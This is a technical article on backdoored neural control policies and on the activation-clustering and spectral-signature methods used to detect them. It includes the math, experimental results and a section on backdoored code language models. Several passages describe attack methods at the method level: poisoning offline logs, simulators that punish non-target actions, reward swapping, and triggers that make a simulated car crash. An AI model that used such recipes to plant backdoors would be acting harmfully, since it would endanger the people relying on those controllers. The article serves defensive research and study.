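# Activation clustering and spectral signatures for finding backdoors in control policy networks

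## Backdoored control policies and what a defender can observe

A control policy is a neural network that maps observations (sensor readings or camera images) to actions at each time step. Such networks move simulated and physical robots, keep cars in lane in driving simulators and play video games. Most are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the network's actions and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the sum of the scores (the return).

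A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a network, hidden until a chosen input, the trigger, appears. Many researchers call this a trojan. A brief trigger can do lasting harm in a controller because every action changes the next observation. For example, a few bad motor commands can leave a robot in a position that good commands can't correct.

Three families of methods use a policy's input data and hidden-layer activations to search for backdoors or try to disable them. Activation clustering splits the activations into two groups and checks whether one group consists of samples that carry the trigger. The spectral-signature method checks whether such samples lie far out along the direction in which the activations vary most. Safe-subspace projection tries to remove the trigger by removing from each observation every component that clean data do not use, without identifying which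 samples carry the trigger. Which of these methods a defender can use depends on what the defender has access to.

### A small controller

Picture a motorised cart that balances an upright pole. Its policy receives three sensor values: the angle of the pole, the speed at which that angle changes, and the cart's distance from the centre of its track. It puts out one continuous action, a motor force between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). In between lie two hidden layers of, say, four units each. With s for the three sensor values, the computation is

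h₁ = f(W₁s + b₁)

h₂ = f(W₂h₁ + b₂)

a = w·h₂ + c

Here W₁, W₂ and w are the weights, b₁, b₂ and c are constants that training also sets, and f is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input. The penultimate layer is the last hidden layer, so its activations here are the four numbers in h₂.

Suppose h₂ = (0.7, 0, 0.3, 1.1) at one moment, with w = (2, −1, 0.5, −1) and c = 0. The action is 1.4 − 0 + 0.15 − 1.1 = 0.45, a moderate push to the right. Suppose also that an attacker has planted a backdoor in the network. The trigger is a cart half a metre right of centre with a motionless pole, and the planted action is full force left. On that input the network might produce h₂ = (0, 1.6, 0, 0.9). The sum is −2.5, which the motor limit clips to −1.

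The sensors influence the action only through these four penultimate activations, so a trigger cannot change the action without changing them. Most detection methods therefore use these activations. A recording of 1,000 time steps gives 1,000 points in a four-dimensional space, and both activation clustering and spectral signatures look for structure in those points.

### Dormant and active

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, write the two states of a backdoor as a pair of conditions:

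π_bd(x) ≈ π_cl(x) and π_bd(f(x)) ≈ π_tar(f(x))

π denotes a policy's probabilities over actions, x an observation, and f(x) that observation with the trigger inserted. The backdoored policy π_bd acts much like a clean policy π_cl while the backdoor is dormant, and like π_tar, the behaviour the attacker wants, once the trigger activates it. The trigger can appear in a single observation, such as a patch of pixels in the corner of a video frame, or span several steps, such as a series of moves by an opponent.

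Whether the trigger could occur on its own matters a good deal for detection. *Backdoors in DRL* (deep reinforcement learning; Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) studies in-distribution triggers, which consist of values or objects that could plausibly occur in normal operation. A pixel pattern that no camera would record is out-of-distribution, and to use it an attacker generally has to alter the signal between the sensor and the network. With an in-distribution trigger, the attacker only needs to arrange the surroundings. In one of the paper's grid-world tasks, the agent has to get past ten randomly placed lava squares, and the trigger is five lava squares in the shape of a cross. The cart's trigger above is also in-distribution, since neither reading is unusual.

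Such triggers are risky for the attacker because they can appear by chance while the victim is testing the policy, and the policy may fail to learn them during training. In the lava task, only 99 of 741 backdoored policies reached 95% success on the planted behaviour, whereas all 496 clean policies learned the ordinary task. But with a simulated robot car, the same group succeeded in 239 of 240 attempts. The planted behaviour can also appear without the exact trigger. In a memory task with coloured walls, the policies often switched to it when the colours merely resembled the trigger, until the researchers added near-misses to the training as clean examples.

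### How a backdoor gets in

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison recorded data. In offline reinforcement learning, a developer trains a policy on someone else's log of observations, actions and rewards, without running the robot. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to poison such a log. The attacker first trains a policy to get the lowest return it can, which provides a bad action for any observation. The attacker then takes 10% of the records, writes the trigger into each observation, replaces the action with the bad one, and assigns a reward higher than three quarters of those in the dataset. For three simulated robots, the trigger was three velocity readings set to their median values in the data, so each reading was ordinary on its own.

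When 10% of the samples carried the trigger, performance without the trigger fell by an average of 3.4% across the three robots and a driving task. One hopping robot, whose policy was trained only to imitate the actions in the data, had an average return of 3,544 without the trigger and 699 when the trigger appeared for 20 of 1,000 steps. The averages include some policies that never worked, such as a hopper trained with one of the nine algorithms, which had a return of 496 and was unaffected by the trigger.

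Later attacks need less access and fewer poisoned samples. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who supplies the simulator but cannot read or change the rewards, which the user's own code computes. In the paper's robot experiments, the simulator inserts the trigger at about 1% of time steps. If the policy then chooses an action close to the attacker's target, the simulation continues normally. Otherwise, the simulator ignores the policy's commands for several steps and executes random ones. Random motion nearly always lowers the reward, so ordinary training teaches the policy to choose actions close to the target when the trigger appears.

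On a simulated hopping robot, the trigger produced the planted action 94.1% of the time (the attack success rate). Without the trigger, the backdoored policies had an average return of 2,321, compared with 2,085 for policies trained in an honest simulator. That gap was no larger than the spread between training runs. The trigger was an extra input flag appended to the state, which is very different from an in-distribution trigger. The researchers also used image triggers and moved the policies onto physical robots. With the trigger in view, a wheeled robot that had learned to cross an intersection accelerated, almost never turned, and crashed. The published velocity data for that robot cover two runs.

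An attacker who controls the whole training process can tamper with the reward. Ashcraft and colleagues did this with a robot car that has to reach a green circle and avoid a red one. They swapped the rewards for the two circles whenever two moving obstacles held fixed positions around the car, which was the trigger. The backdoored policies drove to the green circle 98% of the time without the trigger and to the red one 98% of the time with it. Clean policies ended up at the red circle in only 3 to 4% of episodes with the same obstacle arrangement, so the obstacles alone do not explain the effect.

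*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack that writes a backdoor into the weights of a clean, already trained network, so there is no poisoned training data to examine.

### What the defender holds

The best-placed defender is a developer who has the poisoned training data, either a public log they downloaded or a record of every state that a tampered simulator returned. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need triggered samples in the data they examine. This data contains some, so the defender can run all of it through the trained network, collect the activations and apply either method. Projection is harder to justify with this data alone, since it needs data known to be clean.

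Many defenders have only the finished network. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, that organisations often get their models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the training data. The programme therefore concentrated on inspecting finished models rather than searching for poisoned samples. Such a defender can still make clean rollouts, which are recorded runs of the policy in an environment known to contain no trigger. Activation clustering is useless on these rollouts because it divides any data into two groups, and here both are clean. Spectral signatures don't help either, because there are no poisoned samples to detect. Safe-subspace projection is the one family that fits, because it learns from clean data what normal observations look like.

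Rathbun and colleagues point out that a defender using a tampered simulator cannot collect clean rollouts from it, because the simulator itself carries out the attack. Recording rollouts on the physical machine would avoid this problem but has drawbacks. For now, they recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the user can inspect, though they admit that inspection is fallible.

A defender may also watch the network in operation, seeing each observation and activation as it occurs. Projection still works in this setting, because it acts on an observation before the policy receives it, but the defender must have fitted it on clean rollouts beforehand. Clustering and spectral signatures become possible only after the trigger has appeared in the log, and so after the attack. Even then, triggered samples may be very rare. If one run in a hundred contains a 20-step trigger, and each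 run lasts 1,000 steps, 0.02% of the samples carry it. Other runtime methods compare live behaviour with a clean baseline. Yu and colleagues, for example, measure how far the action probabilities drift from their averages in clean runs.

Experiments do not always match a real defender's position. Gong and colleagues tested the two activation methods by feeding each trained policy a mixture of triggered and normal observations. This reasonably approximates the position of a defender who holds the poisoned dataset, but a defender with only the trained network could not assemble such a mixture without already knowing the trigger.

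### Precision, recall and the chance level

The scores in detection experiments are precision, the share of flagged samples that are triggered; recall, the share of triggered samples that the detector flags; and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 100 of 1,000 observations carry the trigger and a detector flags 150, of which 60 are triggered, its precision is 60/150, or 40%, its recall is 60/100, or 60%, and its F1 score is 0.48. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a detector that flags nothing is right on 90% of the observations.

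Of the 1,000 observations, 100 carry the trigger, so flagging 150 at random would catch about 15 of them, for a precision of 10%, a recall of 15% and an F1 of 0.12. Flagging more observations at random raises recall but not precision, and flagging all 1,000 gives perfect recall and an F1 of 0.18. When 10% of the observations are triggered, a precision near 10% is therefore no better than guessing, and an F1 below 0.18 is worse than flagging everything. Chance precision always equals the share of triggered samples in the data under test, so at a share of 1%, a precision of 10% would be ten times the chance level.

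### How large controllers are

Real controllers that work from sensor values have the same shape as the cart's network, with wider layers. The defaults of training libraries are a reasonable guide to their size. The table draws on the documentation of two libraries, Stable Baselines3 (*Policy Networks*) and d3rlpy (*Network Architectures*), and on a forum answer about an older version of a third, RLlib (*Default Model Size Question*). The abbreviations in the middle column name training algorithms.

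| Source | Where it applies | Units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Baselines3 | PPO, A2C, DQN | 64, 64 |
| Stable Baselines3 | SAC | 256, 256 |
| Stable Baselines3 | TD3, DDPG | 400, 300 |
| d3rlpy | sensor inputs, all algorithms | 256, 256 |
| *Default Model Size Question* | RLlib, older version | 256, 256 |
| Ashcraft and colleagues | robot car | two or three layers of 181 or 256 |

Gong and colleagues trained their policies with d3rlpy. A network for their hopping robot, which has 11 sensor values and 3 motor commands, would have about 5,100 parameters with two hidden layers of 64 units and about 70,000 with two layers of 256. Some of Ashcraft and colleagues' grid-world policies are smaller still, with final hidden layers of only 32 units. Policies that work from camera images first use a convolutional network to extract features. Stable Baselines3 then adds either the usual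 two hidden layers or a single linear layer, depending on the algorithm.

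## How activation clustering and spectral signatures work

Both methods date from 2018 and were designed for classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In both cases, the attacker takes samples from one class (the source class), adds a trigger to each, labels them as another class (the target class) and puts them in the training set. The attacker doesn't control training, and the defender has the poisoned training set.

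### Activation clustering

Activation clustering relies on the idea that a backdoored classifier can give the same answer for two different reasons. It can label an ordinary speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of the sign's own features, and give a stop sign with a sticker the same label because it has the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that this difference should show up in the hidden layers even though the outputs are the same. Their procedure has six steps.

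1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training sample through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the samples by the class that the network predicts, and treat each group separately from here on.
4. Reduce each sample's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a few statistically independent components. Distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, and the clustering relies on distances.
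5. Split the group into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm places two centre points, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats until the assignments settle.
6. Decide whether one of the clusters consists of triggered samples.

The researchers got similar results with six, ten and fourteen components. K-means worked better than the three other clustering algorithms they tried. It also splits clean data in two, so detecting a backdoor depends on the last step, for which they proposed three tests.

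The test that needs the least computation compares the sizes of the clusters. If the attacker has poisoned 10% of a class, one cluster should hold about 10% of the samples, whereas a clean class should split roughly in half. Another test uses the silhouette score, which compares each sample's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. A high score means that two clusters describe the data well, which suggests poisoning, and Chen and colleagues put the threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15. The test that needs the most computation retrains the network without the suspect cluster and uses the new network to classify the samples left out. The new network should mostly give clean samples their original label and triggered samples the label of their source class, because it has never learned the trigger. The test divides the number of samples that keep their label by the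 number that go to the most common other class, and a ratio below one marks the cluster as poisoned.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and each poisoned digit was labelled as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters matched the true split between clean and triggered samples with an F1 score of 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels gave 15.8%, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. On photographs of traffic signs, the trigger was a sticky note on a stop sign. On film reviews, it was a nonsense word at the end of a positive review labelled negative. Detection was perfect on both datasets. The traffic-sign tests used poisoned shares of 15% and 33% because training failed to implant the backdoor at 10% or less.

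Of the three tests of the clusters, only retraining was reliable, and it requires a second round of training. Its ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Cluster size was less dependable because two clean classes split 30/70, nearly the same as the 29/71 split in a class of warning signs with 30% poisoned samples. Silhouette scores also overlapped, ranging from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones. The warning signs scored 0.09 in both conditions.

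### Spectral signatures

The spectral-signature method ranks samples instead of clustering them. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) group the training samples by their given labels, then do the following for each class.

1. Record the activations R(x) of a late layer for every sample x in the class.
2. Compute the mean of these activations and subtract it from each one. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
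3. Find the top right singular vector v of M. This is the direction along which the centred activations vary most.
4. Give each sample an outlier score, the square of its centred activations' projection onto v: score = ((R(x) − mean) · v)².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number the attacker could have poisoned.

The defender then retrains the network from scratch on the remaining samples. The method removes samples from every class, so the defender doesn't have to decide whether a class is poisoned. However, it discards some clean data, and the defender has to guess how much of the data might be poisoned.

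The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. The triggers were a single coloured pixel, an X or an L, and the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. In the eight main pairings of source and target class, removal left between 0 and 57 of the 250 poisoned images, and between 0 and 7 of the 500. The retrained networks then misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

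In the run with 57 poisoned images left over, the trigger had worked on only 74% of test images before the clean-up. In the run with 24 left over, it had worked on 83%, and in every run where it had worked on 97% or more, none remained. It seems that the less well a network has learned a backdoor, the fainter the trace the backdoor leaves. This is a problem for defenders because retraining on a few leftover samples might strengthen a half-learned backdoor, although it didn't in these runs.

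Simpler statistics failed because the lengths of the activation vectors overlapped heavily between clean and poisoned images, as did their projections onto a random direction. Running the method on the raw pixels also failed. The poison shows up mainly in the spread of the activations. Adding poisoned planes to the bird class moved the mean activation by only 6.2, against a mean vector of length 79, but raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613.

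### How far apart the means must lie

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition that guarantees the method works. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and suppose neither the clean nor the triggered activations have variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two means is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold along the top direction separates the groups, with less than a fraction ε of each on the wrong side.

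The reasoning starts from the variance of the mixture. Write Δ for the difference between the two means. Along any direction u (a vector of length 1), the variance of the mixed data is

(1 − ε) · (clean variance along u) + ε · (triggered variance along u) + ε(1 − ε)(u · Δ)²

The last term is the only one that depends on the gap between the groups, and it is largest when u points along Δ. If the gap is wide enough, this term outweighs the others and the top direction must lie close to Δ. The gap must also be wide enough for a threshold to fit between the groups. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction σ²/t² of any distribution lies more than t from its mean, and this bound equals ε when t = σ/√ε. The required gap therefore grows as the poisoned share shrinks. It is 7.7σ at a share of 10%, 24.5σ at 1% and 155σ at 0.025%.

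The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed even when the condition is not met. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary. For real samples rather than idealised distributions, they raise the 6 to 10 and require the samples to be independent. The number required grows with the size of the layer divided by ε. For a layer of 256 units and an ε of 1%, that ratio alone is 25,600.

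### A constructed example

These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. Suppose a layer has only two units. Along the first axis, the trigger axis, clean and triggered activations each have a variance of 1, and their means are 6 apart. Along the second, the wide axis, both groups have the same mean and a variance of 4. If a share e of the samples is poisoned, the total variance is 1 + 36e(1 − e) along the trigger axis and 4 along the wide axis, regardless of e.

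| Poisoned share | Variance, trigger axis | Variance, wide axis | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.24 | 4 | trigger axis |
| 1% | 1.36 | 4 | wide axis |
| 0.025% | 1.01 | 4 | wide axis |

The top direction points to the trigger only at the 10% share, which is just above the switching point of about 9.2%. In a set of 1,000 samples, a 10% share means 100 triggered samples, and removing the 150 highest-scoring samples catches nearly all of them. At 1% there are 10 triggered samples, and the defender removes the 15 samples furthest out along the wide axis, where triggered and clean samples look alike. On average this catches 0.15 of the 10, the same as random removal.

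At a share of 1%, the triggered samples are still six standard deviations from the clean ones, and a defender who knew the trigger axis could pick out almost every one with a single cut-off. But there are so few of them that they add too little variance to pull the top direction back to the trigger axis. To do that, they would have to be more than 17 units away at a share of 1%, and about 110 units away at 0.025%.

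The formal condition is stricter than necessary in this example. With σ² = 4 and 10% of the samples poisoned, it requires a distance of 15.5 units, but 6 are enough.

K-means has the same problem because it favours the split that removes the most variance. Separating the triggered samples removes e(1 − e) · 36, which is 3.24 at a share of 10% and 0.36 at 1%. If the activations follow a bell curve, cutting the data in half along the wide axis removes about 2.55. At 10%, k-means therefore separates the clean samples from the triggered ones. At 1%, it splits the clean data in half and divides the triggered samples between the two clusters. Rescaling both axes to equal variance, as independent component analysis normally does, changes the numbers but not the outcome in either case.

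One of two obvious repairs is to score samples along several directions at once. If the defender sums the squared projections on both axes, the 15 samples removed at a share of 1% include seven or eight of the 10 triggered ones. This is less simple with hundreds of units, because every extra direction adds variation from clean samples to the scores.

The other repair is whitening, which rescales the data first so that clean activations have equal variance in all directions. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) contains a general version of the example above, in which enough clean variance turns the top direction almost entirely away from the poisoned samples. Filtering then only raises the poisoned share of the data. Whitening helps if the defender can estimate the clean spread without distortion from the poisoned samples. An ordinary estimate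 includes their variance, so whitening with it makes the variance equal in all directions and the top direction random.

SPECTRE, a later variant of spectral signatures, uses a robust estimate for this purpose. In the example, perfect whitening at 1% poisoning would make the trigger axis the top direction, with a variance of 1.36 compared with 1 in other directions. At 0.025%, the variances would be 1.009 and 1, and reducing the sampling error to the size of that difference would take about 25,000 samples. SPECTRE has also been unreliable in practice. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on small synthetic training sets that stand in for large ones. SPECTRE amplified the signature in some cases but could not separate the backdoored samples on CIFAR-10.

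### Weak points in classifiers

The original experiments used visible triggers, wrong labels and poisoned shares of at least 5% of a class. Later work relaxed each of these.

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) made poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class and carry the correct label. They adjusted the pixels slightly until the images' activations resembled those of source-class images with the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training data. They added 100 of these images to 800 clean ones and ran spectral signatures, assuming the defender knew which class to check. The method removed 135 images per run. These included no poisoned images in eight of the ten class pairs, 8 in one pair and 55 in the other. Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught 15 poisoned ones on average, so the method did worse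 than chance in nine of the ten pairs. The poisoned images evidently lay nearer the middle of the class than many clean ones did.

How well both methods worked also depended on the type of trigger and on the dataset. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, tested them against seven kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10 and six on a German traffic-sign dataset, one at a time, and measured how often the trigger still worked after clean-up and retraining. Without a defence, the trigger worked on average 79% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 74% on the traffic signs. Activation clustering reduced these averages to 66% and 60%, and spectral signatures reduced them to 22% and 51%.

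Results for individual triggers varied widely around these averages. On CIFAR-10, after spectral signatures was applied, a single-pixel trigger worked only 1.3% of the time, but a small checkerboard patch still worked 89% of the time. On the traffic signs, the patch worked less than 1% of the time, while two triggers that blend a pattern into the whole image still worked 97% and 100% of the time. When the researchers planted all the backdoors at once, both methods failed. Spectral signatures did best of the existing defences on CIFAR-10, but three of the triggers still worked almost every time.

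The most thorough study of the spectral method's settings is *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). Le, Le-Cong and colleagues planted backdoors in CodeBERT and CodeT5, two language models that write one-sentence summaries of Python functions. The trigger was either a fixed piece of dead code, randomly generated dead code, or variable names adapted to each function. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. The team then tried 28 settings of the spectral method on each of nine combinations of trigger and poisoned share, varying the number of singular directions, the model that supplied the activations, and the percentage of data removed.

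Earlier studies had used ten directions and removed one and a half times the poisoned share. By the paper's count, this setting was not the best in six of the nine combinations. In five of them, another setting gave a lower attack success rate, sometimes by a very large margin, and in the sixth both settings stopped the attack completely. With random dead code at 5%, the usual setting left the attack success rate at 100%, while the best one cut it to 4.3%. At 10%, no setting worked, and the lowest success rate was 99%.

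How many directions to use depends on the poisoned share, as the constructed example suggests. At 1%, settings with one to three directions left an average attack success rate of 98%, and settings with ten or more left 11%. Le and colleagues add that few directions work better at 5% and 10%, but the evidence for this is thin. The average success rate was 76% with few directions and 82% with many at a share of 5%, and 90% and 92% at 10%, differences well within the margins of error. In a test with a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, using fifty directions instead of ten at 1% halved the success rate of two triggers, while the third still worked every time.

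Recall was also a poor predictor of protection in the study. Across all settings, the rank correlation between recall and the protection achieved after retraining was 0.31, and it was close to zero when triggered samples made up 5% or 10% of the data. This is probably because even a detector with high recall can miss enough triggered samples for the attack to work. If it finds 90% of them in a set where they make up 10%, about 1% of the remaining data still carries the trigger, and 1% was enough for a perfect attack. The share of clean samples in the remaining data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. But a defender can't compute either figure, or pick the best of the 28 settings, without knowing which samples carry the trigger.

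Le and colleagues also examined which poisoned functions went undetected. When CodeBERT supplied the activations, the missed functions were longer than the detected ones and had more branches and loops. With CodeT5, they were shorter and simpler. So a function's length and complexity, which are unrelated to the trigger, affected its score, and the effect ran in opposite directions in the two models.

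### What changes in a controller

Everything so far assumes that the defender can group samples by class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) covers only classification because most of the literature does. It also distinguishes the poisoned share of the whole dataset from the poisoned share of one class. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 250 poisoned images are only 0.5% of the training set but about 5% of the target class, so grouping by class raises the poisoned share about tenfold before the method is applied.

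Continuous actions don't provide such groups. The cart policy, for example, may output a different force at every time step. The defender can either pool all the samples or divide the range of actions into bins and treat each bin as a class.

Pooling leaves the poisoned share at its value for the whole dataset, which is about 1% for the tampered simulator of Rathbun and colleagues. This is well below the point at which the top direction switches in the constructed example. Pooling also brings in a lot of clean variation. The cart's action is a weighted sum of its last hidden activations, so these activations must spread out whenever the policy uses its full range of forces. This spread is unrelated to the trigger and acts like the wide axis in the example.

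Binning the actions can restore some of the concentration. Suppose the defender divides the cart's force into five equal bins, the clean policy pushes hard to the left on 4% of time steps, and the trigger, which forces a hard left push, appears on another 1%. Then 20% of the samples in the leftmost bin carry the trigger. This works only if the attacker wants one particular action. In the poisoned logs of Gong and colleagues, the planted action was whatever a deliberately bad policy would do in that situation, so triggered samples could land in any bin. The number of bins also grows quickly with the number of motors. Five bins per motor make 125 combinations for a hopping robot with three motors and 15,625 for a robot with six, and most of them would hold few samples or none.

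Whatever the grouping, two clusters may only reflect two operating regimes. A walking robot alternates between having a foot on the ground and having it in the air, and the cart alternates between pushing left and pushing right. K-means may well find such a division in a clean policy, and the silhouette score could be high because the regimes are distinct. If both regimes are common, the size test would correctly pass them as clean. A rare regime, such as recovery from a stumble, would form a small, compact cluster, just as a backdoor would.

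Mixed groups are not a problem in themselves. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, poisoned it, and still separated the triggered samples almost perfectly. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of pets, and their clean-up removed every poisoned image. But Chen and colleagues suspect that the merged digits stayed close together because they shared a label, so the network never had to tell them apart. A controller's regimes call for different actions, so training will push their activations apart for the same reason that it separates a trigger from clean data.

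Retraining without the suspect cluster, the most reliable test for classifiers, is also harder to interpret for control policies. When Chen and colleagues left out half of a clean class, the network still learned the label from the other half. But a policy retrained without any examples of recovery from a stumble will have learned nothing about stumbles. Its actions in those situations will probably differ from the recorded ones, which counts as a sign of poisoning in this test. The defender also has to choose how large the difference must be, because two continuous actions almost never match exactly. A policy trained in a simulator collects its own data, so removing samples and retraining changes the dataset as well as the network.

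Time steps from one run are also far from independent. The cart's state barely changes from one step to the next, so 25,000 consecutive steps contain much less information than 25,000 separate photographs, and the sample sizes in Tran and colleagues' proof do not apply.

Part of the difficulty disappears for policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as those that play Atari games, because the chosen action can serve as the label. However, a policy may choose the same action for quite different reasons.

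## First tests on Atari players and a traffic controller

The earliest test of activation clustering on a control policy ran into this last problem. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in policies that play six Atari games, then tried to find one of the backdoors by clustering.

### A patch in the corner of Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to keep a ball in play. The policy reads video frames and gives a probability to each of four actions. The trigger was a 3-by-3 patch of a single shade in the top left corner of the latest frame, where nothing relevant to the game happens. Training ran for 80 million game states, and the attacker stamped the patch on 20,000 of them (0.025%) at regular intervals. On a stamped state, the attacker set the reward to 1 if the policy took the target action and to −1 if it didn't. In a stronger version, the attacker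 also replaced the policy's action on stamped states, half the time with the target action and otherwise with a different one.

The backdoored policies chose the target action 99 to 100% of the time when the patch was in view. With the patch, the Breakout player from the stronger attack lasted 24 frames on average before losing a life, while a clean player lasted 723. Without the patch, the backdoored player lasted 660 frames and the clean one 613, a gap much smaller than the spread between runs.

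Kiourti and colleagues then acted as a defender who has the training data. They ran activation clustering with two clusters on the samples for which the policy chose the target action, but this didn't reveal the backdoor. They report this in a paragraph and two plots, without precision, recall or silhouette scores.

### The shortage of triggered samples

Their explanation is that 20,000 samples among 80 million are too few to form their own cluster. The separation condition from the previous section partly supports this. With a triggered share of 0.025%, it requires the clean and triggered means to lie 155 standard deviations apart. Grouping by action helps a little. If the policy chooses the target action on a quarter of its steps, that group holds about 20 million clean samples and 20,000 triggered ones, which raises the triggered share to 0.1% and lowers the required gap to 77 standard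 deviations. That is still far more than a network needs to switch its action.

However, the condition applies to spectral signatures, and k-means needs its own calculation. Kiourti and colleagues also noticed that, even without the trigger, the samples for the target action fell into two groups, as if two different things could lead the policy to choose it. The k-means calculation has to allow for this.

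Suppose these clean groups are compact, equally large and a distance D apart, and the triggered samples lie a distance Δ from the nearer one. With only two centres, k-means can isolate the triggered samples and merge the clean groups, or separate the clean groups and merge the triggered samples with one of them. Merging the clean groups leaves a variance of about D²/4 inside the clusters. Merging the triggered samples leaves about eΔ², where e is the poisoned share. K-means looks for the split that leaves less, so for small e it isolates the triggered samples only if

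Δ > D / (2√e)

If 0.1% of the samples are triggered, k-means with two centres would isolate them only if they lay about 16 times as far from the clean groups as those groups lie from each other. A third centre wouldn't help much, because k-means could use it to split one of the clean groups instead. If the clean groups are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, k-means would give the third centre to the triggered samples only when their distance Δ from the clean groups is more than about 18σ.

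The explanation therefore holds for the test as they ran it, but it is incomplete. Kiourti and colleagues also ran the test on a set in which 10% of the samples carried the trigger. With two clusters it failed again, because the triggered samples were grouped with some of the clean ones. With three clusters, the triggered samples formed their own group. This fits the calculation that, at a 10% share, two clusters suffice only if Δ is more than about 1.7 times D, while three suffice once Δ is more than about 2σ. So the Breakout network did separate triggered samples from clean ones, but probably by less than 1.7 times the distance between the two clean groups that led to the same action.

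The researchers probably put the 10% set together for the test rather than taking it from the training data of a more heavily poisoned policy. In the 2020 published version of their paper, Kiourti and colleagues report that stamping 1 million states (1.25%) made the Breakout attack fail. Stamping 20,000 states in one block at the beginning, middle or end of training also failed. An attacker using this method therefore has a reason to keep the share of stamped states low, and a defender is unlikely to see a share of 10%.

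Kiourti and colleagues add that they chose three clusters only because they already knew which samples carried the trigger. This is less of an obstacle with video frames than with sensor readings, because a person can look at the frames. Chen and colleagues had suggested averaging the images in each cluster for a person to inspect, and a cluster of frames with the same patch in the corner should stand out. Kiourti and colleagues don't report trying this.

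They discussed spectral signatures but didn't run the method. They objected that it needs the training data and that the policy has to be retrained after suspicious samples are removed. If the policy collects new experience from a compromised game, the new data may also contain stamped frames. If it learns only from the remaining log, it has no correct actions to copy, because the log records what a backdoored policy did. These are good reasons to doubt the clean-up, but they don't show that the outlier scores would fail to reveal a backdoor.

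The clustering test also covered only the attack with a single target action. In another version, the attacker rewards random actions on stamped states, which is enough to make the player lose. In the game Crazy Climber, the attacker stamped 80,000 states, and each action appeared about 8,900 times among them. Grouping by action would therefore not concentrate the triggered samples.

Later work on image classifiers suggests that failure at low poisoning rates is not specific to controllers. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes tests on large image networks with 0.4% of the data poisoned. On one network, spectral signatures flagged 6% of the triggered samples and 7.3% of the clean ones, slightly worse than chance. Activation clustering also failed at this rate.

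In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) found that a Breakout policy's activations differed when a trigger was present, however well the trigger blended into the game. Their detector learns what is normal from clean samples alone, so it doesn't need triggered samples to form a cluster.

### A car that smooths traffic

Kiourti and colleagues thought policies with continuous outputs were probably vulnerable too, and that they would need new defences because the known ones assumed a fixed list of outputs. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) studied such a policy, the controller of a self-driving car, in *Stop-and-Go*.

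When people drive one behind another around a ring road, small differences in speed grow into stop-and-go waves with no visible cause. A single automated car can smooth these waves out. Wang and colleagues simulated this on a 230-metre circular lane with 21 vehicles. The policy sets the automated car's acceleration from that car's speed, the speed of the car ahead, and the gap between them. The network has two hidden layers of 256 tanh units, so their activations stay between −1 and 1. The clean controller took about 50 seconds to even out the traffic.

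The attacker drives the car ahead and sets off the backdoor by choosing a speed and a distance. In what Wang and colleagues call the insurance attack, the trigger is a state close to 4.02 metres per second for the automated car, 1.99 for the car ahead and a gap of 2.36 metres. The automated car should brake, but the backdoor makes it accelerate at 0.66 metres per second squared and hit the car in front, whose driver can claim damages. The attack caused a crash in all 20 simulated traffic systems tested. In the congestion attack, a state close to 3.94 and 3.35 metres per second with a gap of 12.31 metres makes the automated car brake sharply, and another state makes it speed up again, which restarts the stop-and-go waves.

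To plant the backdoor, the researchers retrained the clean controller on 80,000 genuine samples and 800 triggered ones, so just under 1% of the data was poisoned. Without the trigger, the backdoored controller's average return was 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one.

### How ordinary the triggers were

Wang and colleagues selected their triggers to resemble genuine data before they planted anything. They measured the resemblance with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre of a dataset, adjusted for how the data spread:

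d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m))

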